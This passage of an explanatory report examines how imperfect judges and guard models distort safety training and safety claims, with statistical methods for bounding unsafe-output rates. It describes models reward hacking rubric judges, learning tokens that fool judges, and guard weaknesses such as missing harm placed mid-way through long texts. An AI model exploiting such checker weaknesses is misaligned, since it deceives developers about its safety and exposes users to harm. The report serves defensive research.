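| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

These percentages are shares of newly credited criteria, so they are much higher than the weak judge's error rates on all criteria. Part of the rise could also come from the model running out of genuine improvements to make. But quality did fall on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact figures might not recur.

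In most of the wrong marks, the judge credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, merely implied the required point, or gave a related idea in place of the one the criterion named. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

A stronger judge could not fix the rubrics themselves. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required correctness or the absence of something carried 8.6%. In the medical run with the strong judge, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first type to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second type to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, which is plausibly why judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

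*Checking the Checkers* also summarises a more controlled test from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The researchers inserted eight biases into the judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. Models took longer to exploit biases that were less connected with the task.

### How far this carries over to safety

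The evidence so far comes mainly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that train a model in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Applying these results to guard models used as rewards is therefore an inference. A likely important difference is that a model in safety training can easily earn the reward legitimately by refusing, while a model that can't solve a mathematics problem can earn it only by exploiting the checker.

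If a model is rewarded only for safety, the most likely failure is that it refuses everything. A mathematics judge that passes an empty reply has made a false accept, but a safety checker would be right to pass one because it contains nothing disallowed. The fault would be in the reward, which gives no credit for helping.

If the reward also includes helpfulness, false accepts can make harmful answers more rewarding than refusals. Suppose that refusing a harmful request gets a reward of 0.3, while a full answer gets 1 if the guard passes it and 0 if the guard flags it. If the guard passes 25% of such answers, their average reward is 0.25, which is less than the reward for refusing. If the model starts using a style in which the guard passes 36%, the average rises to 0.36 and training will favour harmful answers in that style. These rewards are invented, but Eiras and colleagues measured a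 36% false-accept rate for HarmBench's classifier on stories.

Many known errors of guard models depend on properties of the text that the model being checked can control. Guards miss more harm in long texts and when the harmful passage is far from the beginning. A model rewarded for passing such a guard could unintentionally be trained to write long replies with the harmful part in the middle. It would first have to produce such replies often enough for training to reinforce them. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request might never do so, just as rare patterns disappeared in the arithmetic experiments.

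Guard models that return only a label may be harder to manipulate than judges that write out their reasoning, because they resemble the discriminative verifier more than the generative one. But Huang and colleagues compared the verifiers on mathematical answers with a reference, and a guard has no reference on which to base its verdict, so the finding may not apply to guards.

DeepSeek-R1's developers used preference-based rewards only near the end of training, as a precaution against reward hacking. Reward hacking would be harder to detect in safety training than in the experiments above, where researchers could compare the training reward with correct answers. A rising safety score could mean that the model has become safer or that it has learned to produce outputs the guard wrongly rates as safe. Scores from a second guard could rise in the same way if it has the same weaknesses.

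### Mitigations and the errors they address

Researchers have tried several remedies, usually against one kind of error at a time:

| Mitigation | Errors in the test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the learning signal for estimated error rates | Correct answers rejected because of their format | Score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without the adjustment | Gupta and Joshi |
| Have a language model recheck answers that the rules reject | False rejects in mathematics | Accuracy 2.3 points higher, with 25.7% more training time | Huang and colleagues |
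| Retrain the judge on tokens known to fool it | False accepts that models had learned to trigger | Average number of false accepts in training fell from 655 to 42 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Use an exact checker at regular intervals | False accepts inserted into an arithmetic checker | Every 10 steps turned plateaus into delays, and every 2 steps prevented collapse | Egashira and colleagues |
| Use a stronger rubric judge | Criteria wrongly marked as met | No upward trend in the share of wrong marks | Mahmoud and colleagues |
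| Have a separate model audit the training outputs | Biases inserted into rubric judges | Detected all six exploited runs | Gupta and Joshi |

None of these results shows that a remedy works against every kind of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody had tested the adjusted learning signal against false accepts that a model can exploit. The adjusted signal also failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. Retraining the judge prevented all eight collapses caused by false accepts, but a new search found other tokens that fooled the retrained judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

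Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without using another judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the point at which the three leading models rated the answers highest. The weak judge's own scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so they did not show when to stop. If used for safety, the measure would depend on the rubric, so it could not detect a category of harm that the rubric left out.

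*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using programs instead of models for every criterion that a program can check, and showing the judge model only the material it needs for each remaining criterion. A safety reward could use programs to check for banned phrases or required warnings, but a judge model would still have to decide whether a passage gives actionable instructions.

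Periodic checks against ground truth apply most directly to safety, but they would be expensive because people would have to do the exact checking that a program did in the arithmetic experiments. Those experiments ran for 500 steps with 256 outputs per step, so checking every tenth step would require 12,800 human labels, and checking every second step would require 64,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 in total. Developers might manage with fewer labels by checking only a sample of each step's outputs, but Egashira and colleagues did not test this.

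The labels would also go out of date. *The Verification Horizon*, a study of rewards for coding agents, concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model it trains gets more capable. If the same is true of safety, developers will have to keep labelling new outputs and correcting the guard for as long as they train against it.

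## What can be claimed from imperfect checks

A developer who runs a fallible checker over a set of outputs can report that at most a certain share of the set is disallowed, under stated conditions and with a stated level of confidence, but cannot truthfully report that none of it is. Epidemiologists make the same kind of claim when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and safety evaluators can use some of the same arithmetic.

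### From the flagged share to the true share

A checker flags the unsafe outputs that it catches and the safe outputs that it wrongly rejects, so:

flagged share = prevalence × unsafe recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − safe recall)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution for prevalence in 1978, for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flagged share + safe recall − 1) ÷ J

Here J is the Youden index, which equals unsafe recall plus safe recall minus 1.

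Suppose a checker with an unsafe recall of 0.80 and a safe recall of 0.99 flags 200 of 10,000 outputs, or 2%. J is 0.79, so the estimated prevalence is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3%. That is about 127 unsafe outputs, of which the checker caught about 101, and the other 99 flags were false alarms. But if the safe recall is really 0.98, the checker would flag 200 outputs even if all 10,000 were safe, and the estimate falls to zero.

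| Safe recall | Estimated prevalence if unsafe recall is 0.80 | Estimated prevalence if unsafe recall is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.99 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.98 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | −1.3% | −2.1% |

A negative estimate means the checker flagged fewer outputs than its false rejects alone should have produced. Evaluators can report it as zero, but their figure for safe recall may be wrong. At this prevalence, an error of one percentage point in safe recall matters more than one of thirty points in unsafe recall, because almost all the outputs are safe.

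If people review the flagged outputs, the safe recall figure isn't needed. If they confirm that 101 of the 200 are unsafe, dividing 101 by the unsafe recall of 0.80 again gives about 127. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates for false alarms by multiplying each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. In the example, this would turn 2% into 1.0%, which is too low because it leaves out the unsafe outputs that the checker missed.

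### How many human labels the correction needs

The two recalls come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the checker have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction for LLM judges and give a confidence interval for it. Their judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the algebra is the same for unsafe and safe outputs. The variance of the estimated prevalence is approximately:

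(f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × s(1 − s) ÷ a + p² × u(1 − u) ÷ b) ÷ J²

Here f is the share of the n checked outputs that were flagged, p is the estimated prevalence, and s and u are the recalls on safe and unsafe outputs. The numbers of safe and unsafe outputs in the calibration set are a and b.

With 10,000 checked outputs, 500 labelled safe outputs and 500 labelled unsafe ones, the 95% interval for the 1.3% estimate runs from about 0.1% to 2.4%, without the paper's small-sample adjustments. About 90% of the variance comes from having only 500 labelled safe outputs. Running the checker on another million outputs would barely narrow the interval, but labelling 5,000 safe outputs would narrow it to about 0.8% to 1.8%. In this example, the paper's rule for dividing a labelling budget would assign about 11 safe outputs for every unsafe one.

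People could also skip the checker, label a random sample of outputs and count the unsafe ones. With the same number of randomly chosen labels, the correction in this example has about one and a half times the variance of a direct count, however many outputs the checker reads. If the checker wrongly rejected only 0.1% of safe outputs, the variance would be about 40% of a direct count's. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat direct counting on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two replies is better, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

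In simulations and on Chatbot Arena, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at least about 95% of the time. But the Chatbot Arena intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. They were narrow enough to distinguish a model that wins half its comparisons from one that wins 80%, but intervals that wide could not show that fewer than 1% of outputs are unsafe.

The result also depends on how people choose outputs to label. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the judge had flagged half of the labelled replies, so its 88% recall on unsafe replies in that sample does not carry over to a model with 10% of its replies flagged. Using the sample's recalls would put that model's prevalence of unsafe replies at about 10%. If 13% of the replies the judge passed are unsafe, as in the sample, the prevalence is about 22%.

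Lee and colleagues explain why such estimates can diverge. When prevalence changes, so does the share of passed outputs that are unsafe, even if the judge behaves exactly as before. The judge's recalls can stay the same, which is why they prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction when the calibration set and the test set have different prevalences. The correction still needs accurate recalls, which should be estimated from a random sample, or from one reweighted to match the proportions of flagged and passed outputs in the traffic it came from.

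### Comparing two models with one judge

When developers compare the safety of two models, calibrating the judge once and using the same recalls for both can make equally safe models look different. Suppose that 5% of each model's replies are unsafe and that the judge's safe recall is 0.95 for both. Its unsafe recall is 0.90 for the first model but only 0.60 for the second, which writes in a style the judge handles badly. The judge flags 9.25% of the first model's replies and 7.75% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first model's recalls gives estimated unsafe rates of 5.0% and 3.2%, so the second model wrongly appears to be about a third safer.

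Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but uncorrected scores from two judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared recalls widened this false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

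Dividing by J magnifies any remaining error. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 1.3 points if J is 0.79, but by 12.5 points if J is 0.08, the value for one of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

Calibrating separately for each model removes the systematic error but can leave confidence intervals too wide to use. In Fiedler's tests, a method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the accuracy that people measured on a sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts it using the judge's scores on a larger set. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, and a useless judge leaves the human result unchanged. On biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J and both recalls for each model, with confidence intervals, and to weaken the claim when J is low instead of looking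 for a more favourable estimator.

### When a check finds nothing

Testers sometimes find no unsafe outputs. If a share p of outputs is unsafe, the chance that n independent outputs are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers who find nothing unsafe in n outputs can rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a perfect checker finds nothing unsafe in 3,000 outputs, testers can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of outputs are unsafe.

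An imperfect checker finds an unsafe output only if it also catches it, which happens with probability p × unsafe recall. The bound becomes:

prevalence ≤ 3 ÷ (n × unsafe recall)

At a recall of 0.25, close to the average for guard models on the longest texts in *LongGuard*, the same 3,000 outputs show only that prevalence is at most 0.4%. The tester would need 12,000 clean outputs to lower the bound to 0.1% again. Outputs can count as clean if people reviewed every flag and found nothing unsafe, so false alarms do not affect the bound.

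The recall is uncertain too. If a checker caught 80 of 100 unsafe outputs in calibration, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 0.72, which raises the bound for 3,000 outputs from 0.125% to 0.14%. The stated confidence also drops to 90%, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. Finding the unsafe outputs for calibration is a harder problem. If testers found them with a similar checker, they probably missed the same kinds of harm that the checker being tested misses, and the measured recall will be too high.

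In Zhou and colleagues' repeat test, none of 370 harmful requests went from a safe reply to an unsafe one. They ran the test at temperature 0, which makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible. For each of the two models tested, they report a 95% interval of 0% to 1.0%. The upper limit is slightly higher than the 0.8% that the rule of three gives.

That bound covers only repeats of the same wording. When the researchers paraphrased, translated or reframed the requests, one model answered 6.2% of them safely in the original wording but unsafely in at least one of the four new versions. The share was 9.2% for the other model and ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across all five models in the study. The zero result was accurate under the test's conditions, but a developer who reported it as the risk of an unsafe answer to the same request in any wording would have understated that risk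 several times over.

### Choosing a threshold to meet a target

Conformal risk control starts with a tolerable rate of harm and uses labelled data to choose how strict the checker should be. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes this kind of guarantee for factual errors. A program splits an output into claims, scores each one and removes those that score below a cut-off. It uses labelled outputs to set the cut-off so that the expected loss on a new output is at most α, a limit the user chooses.

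For safety, the loss could be 1 if the checker accepts an unsafe output and 0 otherwise. Suppose the developer has 999 labelled outputs and wants α to be 1%. The developer makes the checker stricter until it accepts at most 9 unsafe outputs among the 999. If the next output is like another draw from the same collection, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000. Even if the checker wrongly accepts it, at most 10 of the 1,000 outputs, or 1%, have a loss of 1.

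The reasoning requires exchangeability, which means shuffling the old and new outputs together would not change their statistical pattern. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing requests unlike those in the labelled set, and a model update can break it too. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient.

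The 1% in this example is a share of all outputs, including rejected ones. If the checker rejects 90% of outputs, up to 10% of those it accepts could be unsafe without exceeding the limit. The average can also hide differences between topics. If a tenth of the traffic is chemistry questions, and the rate is 5% on those and about 0.56% elsewhere, the average is still 1%.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies labels and scores as the bottleneck for open-ended text. If the score barely separates safe outputs from unsafe ones, the developer can meet the target only by rejecting nearly everything. Even if the checker accepted none of the unsafe outputs, a target of 0.1% would require at least 999 labelled outputs, and a target of one in a million at least 999,999.

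*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the approach to toxic text and aims to limit bad cases as well as the average. One of its measures is the average toxicity of the worst outcomes, such as the worst half, quarter or tenth. The researchers generated 40 replies to each prompt with Llama 2 7B. They used Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, in place of human raters and retrained a copy of it on biased data to serve as the imperfect checker. The experiment therefore tests how the method performs when two classifiers' scores disagree, not whether it can control harm as people judge it. The worst tenth of outcomes is also a much broader category than the rare failures that concern developers of models with dangerous capabilities.

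### A bound that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a bound that holds even when an attacker writes the prompt. Their system, VALID, uses a capable model L to write replies and a smaller guide model G that has trained only on text from a permitted domain, such as medicine. It accepts a reply y to a prompt x if:

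log₂(L(y|x) ÷ G(y)) ≤ k × N

L(y|x) is the probability that the capable model writes exactly y in response to x, and G(y) is the probability that the guide writes y without seeing any prompt. N is the number of tokens in the reply, and k sets how strict the test is. After T rejected attempts, the system declines to answer. For any prompt, the probability that it returns y is at most:

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

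On each attempt, the system returns y only if L writes it and the test accepts it. The test accepts y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so each attempt returns y with at most that probability. Adding this up over the T attempts gives the bound. The bound does not depend on the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise it by rewriting the prompt.

Suppose k is 2, T is 1 and a reply has ten tokens. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.05, as it might for a medical reply, the bound is (4 × 0.05)¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If it gives each token only 0.01, because the reply concerns tax fraud, the bound is about one in 100 trillion. Ideally, the limit doesn't interfere with the first reply but makes the second very unlikely.

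The researchers tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the system rejected 10% of texts from the permitted domain. At that setting, for 95% of texts from outside the permitted domain, the system's probability of producing that exact text was below one in 10 billion, whatever the prompt. Tighter limits lowered the score on a medical benchmark, from 73.4% without a limit to 66.7% with a limit of one in 100,000 on every outside text in the test set, and to 47.7% with a limit of one in 10 billion.

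These are limits on exact strings, and someone can give the same dangerous instructions in very many ways. If there were a trillion wordings, each with a limit of one in 10 billion, the limits would add up to 100, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing over every forbidden text is impractical, and report the worst case in a finite test set instead. They suggest that a service handling 10 requests a second would need a limit of about one in a billion to keep an unwanted response to once a year. That calculation is for one particular response, and the same limit on each of 1,000 responses would allow up to about 300 appearances a year in total.

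The guide also checks whether text belongs to a domain, not whether it is harmful. The outside texts in the tests included film reviews and general-knowledge questions, which are obviously different from medical answers. Emde and colleagues say that a weak guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. In another of their examples, a tax chatbot might answer "Once a year" when asked how often to shower, because the guide never sees the question. For the thriller about a chemist, the guide would have to be trained on thrillers, and a working recipe written in that style might look well within the domain.

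### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A bound of 0.1% allows 1,000 unsafe outputs in a million, so a developer with heavy traffic also needs to know about failures that a test of 3,000 outputs would probably miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk by measuring how close each test query comes to producing the behaviour. A query that has drawn only refusals may still have a probability of one in a million of drawing dangerous instructions. They call this the query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

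score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests that the highest scores often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the fitted line gives the worst of 100 queries an elicitation probability of one in 100 million and the worst of 1,000 queries a probability of one in a million. Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log p by a quarter, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.003%, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.04%. Small probabilities can also add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply, at least one harmful reply is over 99% likely.

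The main tests covered requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method still did better than a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, whose forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

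Most of these tests avoided the checking problem because the researchers computed the probability of one specific sentence, or of a keyword in it, directly from the model. In a smaller test with sampled replies, they counted a reply as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. Replacing the keyword search with a fallible judge could ruin the forecast. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000 at random, every query would appear to have an elicitation probability of at least about 0.1%, and the much smaller probabilities on which the forecast depends would be hidden by these errors.

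The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after seeing the model's replies. They also tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set, while a widely used model may receive billions of queries a day. They expect the same trend to continue at that scale, but producing enough queries to check was too expensive.

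### Average rates and attackers

A low average error rate says little about what a determined attacker can obtain, even when the rate is accurate. Amer and colleagues show this with a lower limit on the expected loss from one use of a model:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker obtains a forbidden output that the checker passes, and λ is the smallest loss such an output can cause. This α is unrelated to the α that denotes the limit in conformal risk control.

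Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, attackers succeed 5% of the time, and each success causes at least $10 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least $50 per use, or $50 million over a million uses. Only about five of those million uses would be successful attacks, a rate of 0.0005%, which is too low for a test of 3,000 ordinary outputs to detect. The developer has to estimate the share of uses that come from attackers, their success rate, and the damage per success separately. These estimates can quickly become outdated, because an attacker who finds a reliable method can publish it, raising both the share of uses that come from attackers and their success rate.

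Like any other clean test, a failed search for attacks supports a claim only about what was tested. If 3,000 independent attempts by one group of testers all fail, that group's success rate per attempt is probably below 0.1%, assuming the testers would recognise a success. Another group might have a better method. In Amer and colleagues' terms, a checker that makes no false accepts guarantees that σ is 0 for every attacker, but finding that σ is 0 for one attacker does not show that the checker makes none.

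Amer and colleagues want a content policy to state the tolerated error rate, the assumed use and attacker, and who will review the cases that the checker gets wrong. They also ask developers to distinguish between guarantees they have proved, reliability they have measured, and expectations they have not tested. A claim in this form might read: "In a random sample of English replies from September, each under 1,000 words, at most 0.4% break version 3 of the content policy, with 95% confidence. This does not cover deliberate attacks."

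Developers' published figures supply some of these details. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports the rate of safe completions on challenging conversations for a specified kind of use and content policy. This rate measures the model's replies, not the recall of the classifiers that screen them. It also doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary traffic, because the conversations are meant to be difficult. If an automatic judge grades the replies, a reader would need the judge's recall on both safe and unsafe replies to correct the rate even for those conversations.

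The paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers, by Cunningham and colleagues, reports attacks and ordinary use separately. The probe-based system's refusal rate of 0.050% on ordinary traffic limits how much of that traffic can be disallowed, because the disallowed exchanges that the system catches are among those it refuses:

prevalence ≤ refused share ÷ unsafe recall

If the system catches at least half of the disallowed exchanges in ordinary traffic, at most about 0.1% of that traffic is disallowed, and at most about 0.05% is disallowed and gets through. If it catches only a tenth, those limits rise to about 0.5% and 0.45%. The attack results cannot show what share the system catches in ordinary traffic, because attackers' exchanges differ from ordinary ones. To find out, people would have to label a random sample of the ordinary exchanges that the system passed, and the sample would have to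 be large because few of them are likely to be disallowed.
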